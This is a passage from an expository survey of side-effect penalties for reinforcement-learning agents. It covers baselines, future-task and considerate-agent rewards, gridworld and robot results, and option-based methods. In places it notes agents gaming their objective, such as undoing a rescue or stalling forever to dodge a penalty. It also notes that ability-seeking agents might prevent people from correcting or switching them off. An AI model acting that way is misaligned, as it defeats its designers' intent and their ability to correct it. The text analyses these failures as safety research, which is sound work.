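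The proof also needs the environment to be deterministic. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the person from doing so, and it should not break the vase itself the other 90% of the time. Suppose random events in the reference agent's simulated world are independent of those in the acting agent's world, and a future task is worth 1 if the vase is intact in both. If the acting agent does nothing, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it keeps the person away from the vase, the probability rises to 0.9, so it again has an incentive to interfere. The incentive disappears if random events turn out the same way in both worlds, because the probability is then 0.9 whether or not the agent interferes. A designer can ensure this in a simulator by fixing the random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues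 say it is unclear how to do it anywhere else.

### Three places to start the baseline

The simplest baseline is the initial state. An AUP agent with this baseline stopped the pallet in the Interference gridworld. In the 2018 version of the sushi level, a relative reachability agent with the same baseline took the dish off the conveyor belt, although it could have reached its goal just as quickly without touching the dish.

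The future-task method uses the inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which restarts at every step and compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step only.

Restarting the baseline at each step makes delayed effects hard to penalize. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the crash. Designers therefore add rollouts, which simulate what follows if the agent does nothing more. The vase ends up broken in the simulation that starts after the drop but not in the one without the drop, so the agent gets its penalty when it lets go.

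Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an errand to show that rollouts are not enough. An agent must open the front door to leave the house and go to a store. If it doesn't close the door behind it, the wind knocks over a vase inside.

With a baseline restarted at every step, the agent gets the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because doing nothing from then on would let the wind in. One step later, the broken vase has become the default. Walking away brings no further penalty, and closing the door does not cancel the earlier one. With a baseline run from the start, the comparison is always with a house whose door never opened, so closing the door removes the loss. Suppose the broken vase subtracts 4 from the agent's score and the extra step of closing the door subtracts 1:

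| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted at every step | −4 | −5 |
| Run from the start | −4 | −1 |

The first agent leaves the door open and the second closes it. A penalty on absolute changes, such as AUP's, would make the first agent even less likely to close the door, because saving the vase would count as a second change from the default. The score for closing the door would fall to −9.

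### When the agent undoes its own work

The baseline run from the start also has a fault, called offsetting, which led one version of AUP to return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an agent that has saved it is further from every state with a broken vase than the reference agent is. The same small loss stops the agent from keeping the food in the meal example, and here it gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

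Krakovna and colleagues observed the agent putting the vase back on the belt when they used discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The agent didn't put it back when the penalty ignored distance and counted only whether a state was reachable. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent then had no penalty to offset. No agent with the stepwise baseline put the vase back.

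Closing the door and putting back the vase both undo the agent's own effects, but only closing the door is desirable, because opening it was a means to the errand, while making the vase safe was the purpose of the task. The stepwise baseline discourages both actions, and the inaction baseline encourages both. Krakovna and colleagues propose using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to distinguish the two cases. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is safe, and not only at the moment of rescue, it loses reward by putting the vase back. They think it is fair to ask this of designers, who can be expected to know what the task is for.

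Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept side effects to stay in the rewarded states. Many tasks have no state that marks them as complete. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph of the task instead, if the designer has one. The agent would leave the effects of reaching the goal alone and could undo everything else. This would handle the vase and the door correctly, but they leave tasks without a distinct goal as an open problem.

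Designers have not settled on one baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, from 2025, uses the stepwise baseline because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes doing nothing. If an agent's task involves setting something in motion, such as opening a door or starting a machine, these advantages seem to me smaller than the drawback that the agent has no reason to clean up afterwards.

 

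### What doing nothing means

Both inaction baselines compare the agent's behavior with doing nothing, which is a poor standard for an agent driving a vehicle. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, doing nothing would lead to a crash at every moment, so the stepwise baseline wouldn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but the designer would then have to write a different baseline for each kind of task.

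Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default and need not be safe. Its purpose is to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. This reply is reasonable for a robot that enters a restaurant where someone is eating. It is less convincing once people depend on the agent, because inaction can then cause harm, as when a driver causes a crash by letting go of the wheel.

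Rollouts have a related problem. If the simulation assumes the agent does nothing after its next action, an agent about to jump can't take its own landing into account. Lindner and colleagues recommend simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

### Sushi, vases, boxes and coins

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in small gridworlds like those of the first AUP experiments.

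- In Sushi, the agent can go straight to its goal or take a longer route and remove the dish from the conveyor belt.
- In Vase, the shortest route to the goal runs through a vase.
- In Box, as in Options, the quicker route wedges a box in a corner. Pushing it to the side leaves it movable.
- In Soko-coin, the agent collects two or three coins with as many boxes in the way, and it can save time by pushing the boxes into places where they get stuck. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task itself is irreversible.

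The exact version computed attainable values directly. The approximate version used a small neural network to estimate the value of reaching a goal state from the current state. Both versions used samples of ten future tasks. The table gives the average number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (in the other levels) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
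|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact version with a baseline made no mistakes in the four levels where it could run. Without the baseline, the agent went out of its way to take the sushi in every episode. The reward for returning to the starting state failed wherever the task required an irreversible step, as expected from the omelette example. This reward caused no interference in Sushi only because the moving belt made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did, so the reward was always zero.

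The approximate results matter more for larger environments, since the exact method ran out of memory with three coins. They are encouraging for interference, which fell from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. The share of side effects that remained grew with the difficulty of the level, from 12% of the unassisted agent's total in Vase to 22% in Box, 27% with two coins and 35% with three. The levels differ in more than size, so these figures don't establish a trend with size, but they give no reason to expect the approximation to work well in a realistic environment.

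The tests also left out the hardest cases for the theory. None of them involved a person whose behavior was random, a delayed effect such as the open door, or a task the agent could undo after collecting its reward.

### When the true objective arrives late

Krakovna and colleagues assume that a second task will come and that the agent should be ready for it. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) derive a similar reward from a model in which the designer knows the true objective all along but communicates it late. They compare the agent to the staff of an empty restaurant, who don't know which dish to cook until a customer orders, so they prepare for a range of likely orders.

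In the model, a person knows the true reward function and the agent has only a probability distribution over the possibilities. At some random time $t$, the person reveals the true function. The agent can't learn anything about it earlier, and it can't affect when the person speaks. Once it knows the true function, it simply optimizes it. The open question is how it should act before then, and the answer is to maximize

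$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i\, \bar R(s_i) \;+\; \gamma^t\, \bar V^*(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average of the possible reward functions, and $\bar V^*(s)$ is the average of the best returns the agent could get from state $s$ under each of them. The first term covers the time before the correction, when the agent can only act on its best guess. The second covers the time afterward, when the agent's return depends on what it can still achieve.

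If the person has the same chance $p$ of speaking at every step, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\bar V^*(s)$$

and a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. With $p$ = 0.1, the average reward has a weight of 0.9 and the average attainable value a weight of 0.1. This is a large practical gain, because problems with hidden information are generally much harder to solve than ordinary ones. The future-task reward is approximately the special case in which the true objective is equally likely to be any single goal state.

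Turner and colleagues can also rewrite the solution so that it looks like an impact penalty:

$$\bar R(s) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(\bar V^*(s_{\text{base}}) - \bar V^*(s)\big)$$

The fraction takes the place of λ and gives it a meaning it otherwise lacks. The fraction is 1/9 if the chance of a correction at each step is one in ten, and 1 if it is one in two. An agent that expects an early correction should therefore be more careful to keep its options open.

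But this formula doesn't take a maximum with zero, so gains in ability count in the agent's favor. The baseline term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so removing it would leave the agent's behavior unchanged. The argument therefore justifies the plain future-task reward, which leads the agent to take food from people, but not the filter that prevents this. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived any existing method as an exact solution and that choosing a baseline still relies more on judgment than on theory. If the agent's distribution over objectives reflected how much people care about eating their own food, the first term could discourage the agent from taking it. A designer who could supply such a distribution would have much less need for an impact penalty.

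The model also leaves out the main danger of an agent that values its own abilities. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an agent that seeks more ability to achieve goals may prevent people from correcting it. The agent in the model never has that chance, because the person always gets to speak.

They scored AUP by this standard in two of the earlier gridworlds, Options and Damage. After the agent had followed its policy for ten steps, they computed how well it could do on an objective it had never seen. Over 1,000 random objectives, AUP beat an agent without a penalty 78% of the time in Options but only 49% of the time in Damage, where the median difference was slightly below zero. They couldn't explain why the two levels differed. On the intended objective, which rewards the goal and penalizes the side effect, AUP was far ahead in both levels. On the opposite objective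 it was only slightly behind, so it had kept the ability to pursue either objective.

An additional test makes these results harder to interpret. Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from AUP's penalty, so that the agent lost reward for gaining ability and earned reward for losing it. This is the reverse of what their theory recommends, yet the agent followed the same policies before the correction and got the same scores. Evidently, quite different ways of valuing future ability can produce the same results on these two levels.

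### The key stays in the robot's pocket

All the attainable values in this work measure what the acting agent can achieve. Krakovna and colleagues define them by how quickly the agent can reach a goal, and Turner and colleagues by how well it could optimize the true objective once it knew what that objective was. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise notes that future-task rewards and AUP both protect "the agent's own options". The kitchen agent that left traces of peanut for an allergic cook was using a future-task reward based on its own abilities.

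In the workshop, the robot's attainable value for the person's task starts at 8 and ends at 10, 8, 9 or 8. With that task as the only future task, the two versions of the reward give these scores:

| Ending | Robot's task reward | Plain future-task reward added | Future-task reward with baseline added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the key | 10 | 10 + 10β | 10 + 8β |
| Lock the door with a code only the robot knows | 9.5 | 9.5 + 8β | 9.5 + 8β |
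| Hang the key high | 9 | 9 + 9β | 9 + 8β |
| Hang the key low | 8 | 8 + 8β | 8 + 8β |

The robot keeps the key in both versions, whatever the value of β. The plain reward strengthens this preference because the key makes the robot better at the next task. The baseline removes that incentive by capping every ending at 8, but all four endings then get the same bonus, so the choice depends only on the task reward. If the person's attainable values replaced the robot's in the last column, the scores would be 10, 9.5, 9 + 6β and 8 + 8β, and the robot would give up the key once β passed 1/6.

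## Rewarding the agent for the returns of those who come after it

The workshop robot gives up the key once its reward includes the person's attainable value instead of its own. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues used this substitution to build their considerate agent, which earns its usual task reward and, when it stops, a bonus for how well others can do from the state it leaves behind.

### The considerate objective

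The running example is a kitchen that university students share. The acting agent cooks first, and the others enter only after it finishes. Only the acting agent learns, while the others follow fixed policies and count as part of the environment, because the researchers doubt that a robot could force people to cooperate consistently, or at all.

The acting agent may not know who will come next or what they will want. The designer therefore gives it a finite set of possible value functions and a probability $P(V)$ for each. Each function assigns a value to every state in which the agent might leave the kitchen. The set can represent several people, several guesses about one person, or both. The designer doesn't have to specify the number of people or the actions they can take, because the value functions already reflect both.

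The acting agent's reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not final} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, B(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is final} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the task reward and $B(s')$ is the bonus. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call the weights α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. The agent ignores everyone else if α₂ is 0 and ignores its own task if α₁ is 0. If α₁ is 1, α₂ sets how much task reward a unit of other people's return is worth, as λ does in an impact penalty.

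### Three forms of the bonus

They define the bonus in three ways:

$$B_{\text{average}}(s') = \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

$$B_{\text{worst}}(s') = \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$$

$$B_{\text{loss}}(s') = \sum_V P(V)\, \min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big)$$

The average form rewards the agent for helping as well as for doing no harm. Suppose the workshop robot has a fifth option, hanging the key low and then oiling the stiff lock, which gives the robot a task reward of 7 and the person a return of 9. With α₁ = 1, the robot gives up the key when α₂ passes 1/6 and moves to the low hook at 1/2, as before. When α₂ exceeds 1, it also oils the lock.

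Under the loss form, the robot stops at the low hook. This form caps each value at what the person could have expected in the initial state $s_0$, which was 8, so oiling the lock reduces the robot's task reward and earns nothing. As with the future-task reward, the cap leads to the same choices as a penalty on losses, here with the initial state as the baseline.

The worst-case form scores an ending by the least favorable value function, however unlikely. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest it for avoiding rare disasters, but it can have an odd effect at low weights. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the next person can't reach the high hook. The high hook then earns no bonus under the worst-case form, although it would serve the other 99% fairly well. At α₂ = 0.2, the average form leads the robot to use the high hook, but the worst-case form leads it to keep the key. The low hook still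 earns a bonus, but too little to make up for the reward the robot loses by using it.

The loss form doesn't rule out every harm either. The first version of the paper notes that the agent might still cause harm and then do just enough good to balance it. The cap applies to each value function separately, so helping one person can't offset harm to another. But the robot could break a person's hammer and make up for it by sharpening their saw, as long as the person's expected return stayed the same. If a single value function represents a whole group, the robot could also offset one member's loss with another's gain.

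The initial state is a safer baseline here than in the sushi example because nobody else acts until the agent has stopped. The agent therefore can't earn reward by preventing people from using things up. It could still earn reward by stopping changes that happen on their own, such as food going stale. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues left other baselines to future work.

### The future-task reward as a special case

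The average form includes Krakovna and colleagues' plain future-task reward as a special case. If γ is 1, their method gives the whole bonus at the final state, as the considerate agent's reward does. The two rewards are then identical if α₁ is 1, α₂ equals β, and every value function in the set is the acting agent's own optimal value for reaching some goal state. Under the same conditions, the loss form matches their version with a baseline if the environment is also deterministic and the baseline is the initial state.

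The overlap is fairly narrow. With γ at 1, the future-task method gives every reachable goal the same value. The special case therefore depends only on whether the agent can still reach a goal, and a detour of a hundred steps makes no difference. The considerate objective can account for such detours without discounting, because its value functions can come from any reward, including one with a penalty for each step. They also don't have to be optimal, so they can describe people who do things in their own, less efficient way.

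### Four scenarios in the kitchen

In the kitchen experiments, an agent received a reward of −1 for every action until it had prepared its meal. Both caring coefficients and γ were 1, and the considerate agent used the average form. The researchers trained the next agent first, froze its policy and gave its value function to the acting agent. The acting agent therefore had an exact measure of how well the next agent would do from any state.

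They compared this agent with one that had no bonus and with one whose bonus, like the plain future-task reward, depended on its own ability to do the next agent's task. The table gives the extra steps for the acting agent and then for the next agent, compared with what each would have needed from the initial state without considering anyone else. An infinity sign means the next agent couldn't do its task.

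| Bonus | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Acting agent's own ability | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Next agent's ability | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the agent without a bonus left the fridge open, which spoiled the remaining ingredients. The two agents with a bonus took one extra step to close it. Spoiled ingredients are useless to any cook, so it made no difference whose ability the bonus measured.

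In Peanut and Salt it did, because the next cook had an allergy in Peanut and was short in Salt. A one-step clean would have been enough for the acting agent, but it left the allergic cook no better off than no cleaning. Putting the salt back took one step whether it went on the top shelf or a lower one, so the considerate agent used a lower shelf and saved the short cook a step without taking any extra steps itself.

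Cookies tests whether an agent helps the next one, rather than whether it avoids harming it. The next agent needed two steps to preheat the oven, one to turn it on and one to wait. Both agents with a bonus turned the oven on, which took them one step and saved the next agent two. The considerate agent would therefore do this at any α₂ above 1/2. With the loss form, it would leave the oven off at any weight, because the next agent would lose nothing by starting with a cold oven.

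The researchers designed each scenario to demonstrate a property of the method, and the acting agent had perfect information about the next agent. The results therefore show that the objective produces considerate behavior when its inputs are correct, but not how often such differences in ability matter in an ordinary kitchen.

### Too much consideration

Another gridworld, Craft-World, shows the effect of raising α₂. Two agents, one after the other, had to collect wood and a hammer, fetch the only key to a factory, and make a box there. The researchers trained the first agent 700 times, raising α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01.

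At a weight of zero, the first agent left with the key and the second could not make its box. At small positive weights, the first agent returned the key on its way out, which reduced its own reward little or not at all and helped the second agent a great deal. At higher weights, it began to carry extra materials to the factory for the second agent. Leaving extra wood lowered its own reward by 12, more than the second agent gained, so the average reward of the two went down.

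The drop that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found interesting follows from the formula. When both coefficients and γ are 1, the first agent maximizes the sum of the two returns, so no other weight can produce a higher sum. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent will give up more than the other agent gains. A designer who wants the highest total should therefore set α₂ to 1, if the two agents' rewards are on the same scale. People's rewards usually aren't, which the researchers list as a limitation of their approach.

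### Six agents and a doll

The three forms of the bonus differ most clearly in an experiment with six agents, each with its own entrance to the same area. The agents enter one at a time, play with a doll, leave it somewhere for the others and go out the way they came. Each step reduces an agent's reward by 1. The first agent is the learner, which assigns equal probability to each of the six playing next, and α₂ is 10.

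| Bonus | Where the first agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| None | Nowhere: it takes the doll away |
| Acting agent's own ability | At its own entrance |
| Average | As near as possible to most of the agents |
| Worst case | Where the farthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Losses only | Where it found the doll |

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop version of the work by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, reports the same placements with α₂ = 5.

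Suppose five people enter a corridor through doors at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 meters, the doll starts at 8 meters, and the agent loses little reward by moving it. Under the average form, the agent puts the doll at 2 meters, the median door, because that minimizes the total walk. Under the worst-case form, the agent puts it at 5 meters, halfway between the outermost doors. Under the loss form, the agent leaves it at 8 meters, since moving it either way would lengthen someone's walk.

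In the corridor, moving the doll from 8 to 2 meters shortens four people's walk in by a total of 22 meters and lengthens the fifth person's by 6. The loss form gives the agent no credit for the 22 meters, just as it gave none for the other agents' convenience in the experiment, where any move would have left agent 6 worse off. It protects whatever arrangement the agent finds, even one that suits a single person and inconveniences everyone else. That seems right for a robot that isn't supposed to rearrange the room, but if the owners want the robot to help, it seems to waste opportunities to do so.

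### An agent that never finishes

If the agent receives the bonus only when it finishes, it can have a reason never to finish. In the kitchen, other agents' values are negative because they receive a reward of -1 for each step. The bonus therefore penalizes the agent for finishing, even if it has done no harm, and the agent can avoid the penalty by continuing forever.

Suppose the acting agent receives a reward of −1 per step, γ is 0.99 and α₂ is 10. The agent could finish on its next step, after which the next agent would need 12 steps, for a discounted return of about −11.4. Finishing therefore gives the acting agent −1 for the step and about −112.5 from the bonus. Standing still forever gives it −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so the optimal policy is to stand still.

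Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the average form under three conditions: there is no discounting (γ = 1), the task reward is negative at every step, and the agent has some policy that is certain to reach a final state. They show that a policy with some chance of never finishing has an expected return of minus infinity, because in that case the agent receives a negative reward at infinitely many steps. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite return, so a policy that might never finish can't be optimal.

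Their experiments met these conditions, but many tasks don't. The can-collecting robot in Sutton and Barto's textbook earns a reward of 0 when it waits and no can arrives, so it could put off a negative bonus without losing any reward. With any discounting, an agent also loses only a finite amount of reward by delaying forever, as in the example above.

The future-task reward avoids the problem because its values lie between 0 and 1, so the bonus is never negative. A designer could get part of the same benefit by subtracting $V(s_0)$ from the loss form. The bonus would then be zero for an agent that had made nobody worse off, so that agent would have no penalty to delay. An agent that had already broken something would still gain by delaying when the damage counted.

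### What the setting leaves out

The considerate objective scores only the final state. A robot that carries the workshop key around all day and hangs it up in the evening gets the full bonus, even if people needed the key at noon. The objective's designers say their two-stage setting roughly fits a household robot that works while the residents are out, but not the world in general.

The first version of the paper includes a variant for agents that act at the same time. The acting agent receives a share of the others' expected rewards at every step, so the designer has to supply reward functions instead of value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested it in Craft-World with two agents and the one key:

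| α₂ | Acting agent's return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the acting agent left with the key. At middle weights, it made its own box first and then took one extra step to return the key, which saved the second agent 90. At weights above 1, it let the second agent use the key first and waited to get it back. This changed which agent waited but left the total the same.

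The second agent followed a script. If it needed the key and couldn't find it, it went to where the key should be and waited. A person might instead complain, get a second key cut, or start hiding the first one. People also adjust to considerate behavior. Roommates who learn that the robot always disinfects the counter may stop wiping it themselves, and value functions based on their old habits would then be wrong.

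A subtler limit is that the value of a fixed policy measures what people will get if they carry on as usual, which can be less than what they are able to get. If nobody's routine includes the back door, the robot can block it without changing any value function in its set, even though people lose an ability they had but weren't using. Optimal value functions would reflect the loss if a goal required that door, but using them assumes a skill at planning that few people have.

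The others act only after the agent has stopped, so nobody in the model ever tries to interrupt it. The objective therefore doesn't specify how a considerate agent should respond when someone tries to switch it off.

### Imagining a change of places

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) introduced an earlier method, inspired by the golden rule, that was meant to take others into account without knowing their value functions. The agent uses its own experience to estimate how good its situation would be if it swapped positions with the other agent. A robot that has learned that falling is bad for it can then infer that falling is bad for others too.

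The agent learns two Q-functions. The first, $Q$, covers its own reward in the usual way. The second, $Q_{\text{emp}}$, chooses its actions, and the agent trains it toward the target

$$\sigma\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\,\big] + (1-\sigma)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{\text{swap}}, a')$$

Here $s'_{\text{swap}}$ is the next state with the two agents' positions swapped, and σ is a selfishness weight. At σ = 1 the agent considers only itself, and at σ = 0 it considers only the other agent.

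In one experiment, a robot shared a gridworld with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other, and a harmed cat left the level. The robot received a reward of 1 for each step it survived, up to 500. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time. The cat was the only danger in the level, so a selfish robot made itself safer by removing it.

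In the other experiment, a robot and a human could pick up nine batteries. Each agent's first battery was worth 1 to it, its second 0.9, and so on. A robot that took all nine would collect 5.4, whereas a five-to-four split would be worth 7.4 in total. The rewards were most equal at σ = 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

An agent that imagines changing places with another keeps its own abilities and knowledge. In the Peanut scenario, a robot that pictured itself as the next cook would still have no allergy, so it would make the same mistake as the agent that considered its own ability. In the workshop, it would probably notice the missing key, because the person would be holding the key in the imagined state, but it would not notice the coded lock, because it would still know the code. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledged this limit, noting that a robot may earn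 reward for plugging itself into a wall, which doesn't help a cat. Their method also needed hand-written code to build the swapped state, and it needed to know where the cat was even when the robot couldn't see the cat.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* later compared this method with a newer one in six gridworlds based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a child inside. The agent's only explicit task was to reach a goal quickly. The empathic agent rescued the trapped person when the vat was close to its route, but did poorly when the rescue required a detour. It also smashed empty vats that were in its way.

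The newer method combines an empathy term, which evaluates the other agent's position using value functions for random rewards, with a penalty for losses in the agent's own abilities. With both terms, the agent rescued the person in more than 99% of late training episodes in all four levels that included a person. In the simplest level without a person, the agent left fewer than 1% of the vats standing with only the empathy term, compared with 99% with both. An objective based entirely on other agents doesn't protect things that none of those agents will use, which is a good reason to combine the two kinds of term, at least where the designer can't list everyone who might come along later.

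The same researchers object that the considerate objective needs other people's rewards or values, which are hard to obtain. Their replacement relies on the agent's own experience, so it would again have trouble with the peanut allergy. Other recent designs also avoid needing others' rewards by relying on the agent's own values, with the same drawback. In *EMOTE* (2023), the agent searches for a state in which its own best action would match what the other agent did, and uses its own values for that state to estimate the other's. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent applies its own value estimate to what another agent observes. It can then recognize that an agent that has just cleaned a river will soon have apples to pick, even though that agent has earned nothing so far.

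### From considerate to pluralistic agents

In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues connect their considerate agent to pluralistic alignment, the aim of making AI systems fit a diversity of human values instead of a single set. They replace the student cook with a robot chef in a dormitory that cleans up after cooking, leaves some milk for others and avoids contaminating food for residents with allergies. The paper reuses the 2022 formulas and reports no new experiments, but it now uses the set of value functions mainly to represent people who want different things, as well as uncertainty about what someone wants.

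They also define a pluralistically aligned agent as one that pursues its own goals in a way that helps maximize the welfare of the whole group. Where people's welfare depends on achieving their own goals, the agent should try to preserve their ability to do so. It doesn't have to conform to everyone's preferences or to social norms, though it will often do both.

This definition requires much more than avoiding side effects. An agent that maximizes the group's welfare should preheat ovens and move dolls, so the definition fits the average form better than the loss form. It also makes people's abilities a means to the group's welfare. If taking one resident's key raised the total, the agent would have no reason under this definition to leave the key with them. Alamdari and colleagues mention ways of combining values that favor the worst-off, and say their work doesn't settle what pluralistic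 alignment means for agents.

### Robots that share their value functions

The objective has now worked outside gridworlds, on pairs of robots. In *Leave It Better Than Found*, Gomez Andreu, Amir and colleagues (2026) study two robots that use the same space one after the other and have never trained together. The first robot maximizes its own return plus a weight times the second's expected return from the state the first leaves behind. This is the average form with a single, known value function.

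The second robot sends its value function, which it learned during its own training, to the first. The first robot then replans every few steps, looking 20 to 40 steps ahead. It puts both robots' returns on a common scale and gives the second robot's return four times the weight of its own. The method, called PAVE, includes a filter that reduces the weight of the second robot's value estimate in states unlike those in its training data.

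The experiments consisted of five simulated tasks and one with real robots. In the task with real robots, the first robot had to push a table aside to clean under it, and the second, which couldn't move the table, had to get through a narrow passage. The results table shows how often the second robot succeeded.

| Task | First robot ignores the second | PAVE | PAVE without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
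| Drive an arm to an object it must grasp | 32.7% | 81.2% | 93.8% |
| Clear an obstacle near a passage | 45.8% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| Warehouse handover | 99.3% | 99.8% | 58.3% |
| Handover, central area unusable | 49.8% | 89.9% | 32.5% |
| Handover, central area new to the second robot | 85.4% | 98.2% | 73.9% |
| Move a table (real robots, 20 trials) | 30% | 70% | – |

The average gain in the five simulations was 27.9 percentage points, and the first robot succeeded at least as often as before in all six tasks. A version that replanned without the second robot's value function produced at most 14.2% of the gain, so replanning alone doesn't explain the results.

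The last column shows how much the method depends on accurate value estimates. In two of the warehouse tasks, the second robot had never trained with objects in the central handover area, yet its value function rated that area highly. Without the filter, the first robot acted on this rating and left objects there, or in places where no handover was possible. The second robot then did worse than if the first had ignored it. In the arm task, however, the filter discarded estimates that happened to be right, and success fell from 93.8% to 81.2%.

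These are good results, but they come from tasks in which the first robot could accommodate the second with little sacrifice. It could push the table to one side as easily as to the other, so it could still succeed even with a heavy weight on the second robot's return. The experiments don't test how the method behaves when one robot can succeed only by making the other do worse.

Gomez Andreu and colleagues also assume that the order of the robots is known, that both robots describe the world in the same way, and that the second is honest about its values. A dishonest robot could steer the first into making the space worse, or even dangerous. A robot trained by reinforcement learning can send its value function, but a person who lives in the rearranged room has none to send, so the designer has to estimate one.

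## Protecting particular skills, plans and knowledge

A designer who can't obtain a person's value function may still be able to list things the person should remain able to do. Several methods directly protect the abilities on such a list. Most check only whether the person can still do each thing, not how well.

### Options that others can start

In reinforcement learning, an option is a self-contained piece of behavior with three parts. Its initiation set contains the states in which it can start, its policy determines the actions taken while it runs, and its termination condition gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, the option of collecting a package from a locked mail room can start in any state where the person can reach the key. The person then fetches the key and opens the door, and the option ends when they have the package.

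Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried options in place of value functions in the bonus that their considerate agent receives when it stops. If $P(I)$ is the probability that the next agent will attempt the option with initiation set $I$, the bonus for ending in state $s'$ is

$$B_{\text{option}}(s') = \sum_I P(I)\,\mathbb{1}[s' \in I]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[s' \in I]$ is 1 if the option can start from $s'$ and 0 otherwise. The bonus is therefore the probability that the next agent can start the option it intends to carry out. The paper describes the weight α₂ as a budget for how much of its own reward the acting agent will give up to let another agent start an option.

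In their mail-room experiment, the acting agent fetches the key, collects a package and leaves the key in one of three storage places, losing 1 point for every step. Each of five other agents is equally likely to come for a package next, but some can't enter every room.

| α₂ | Where the agent leaves the key | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the closest place | 40% (C and D) |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% (A, B, C and D) |
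| 25 | The common area, far away | 100% |

Leaving the key in Room 2 instead of Room 1 raises the bonus by 0.4α₂. At a weight of 1, that is worth less than one step, and at a weight of 5, it is worth two. Leaving the key in the common area adds another 0.2α₂, which is worth one step at a weight of 5 and five steps at 25. Agent E, the only one who can't enter Room 2, gets access last because the key has to travel farther to reach a place E can enter, and E is only one of five possible visitors.

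The bonus depends only on whether an option can start, so it doesn't account for inconvenience. Suppose the person in the workshop can start their task with the key on either hook. Keeping the key scores 10, the high hook scores 9 + α₂ and the low hook scores 8 + α₂. The robot gives up the key when α₂ exceeds 1, but it never uses the low hook. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that multiplies the indicator by the person's value in that state, which would capture the difference in convenience between the hooks but again requires a value function.

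They also suggest giving a negative weight to options whose results the acting agent dislikes. For example, if a deer could eat the vegetables in a garden, the agent might build a fence to stop it. The same formula can thus lead the agent to protect an ability or remove it, depending on whether the designer makes the weight positive or negative.

### Planning around other agents' goals

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses symbolic planning, in which an agent searches an explicit model of the world instead of learning from experience. Each state in the model is a set of true facts, such as "the door is open". Each action has a list of facts that must be true beforehand, a list of facts it makes true and a list it makes false. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that makes the goal facts true, and by default it ignores what else the sequence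 changes.

They distinguish three kinds of side effect:

- A fluent side effect is any change to a fact that the goal didn't ask for. (Planners call changeable facts fluents.)
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan and has no way to achieve it afterwards.
- A policy side effect occurs when another agent's particular way of achieving a goal stops working, even if a different way remains.

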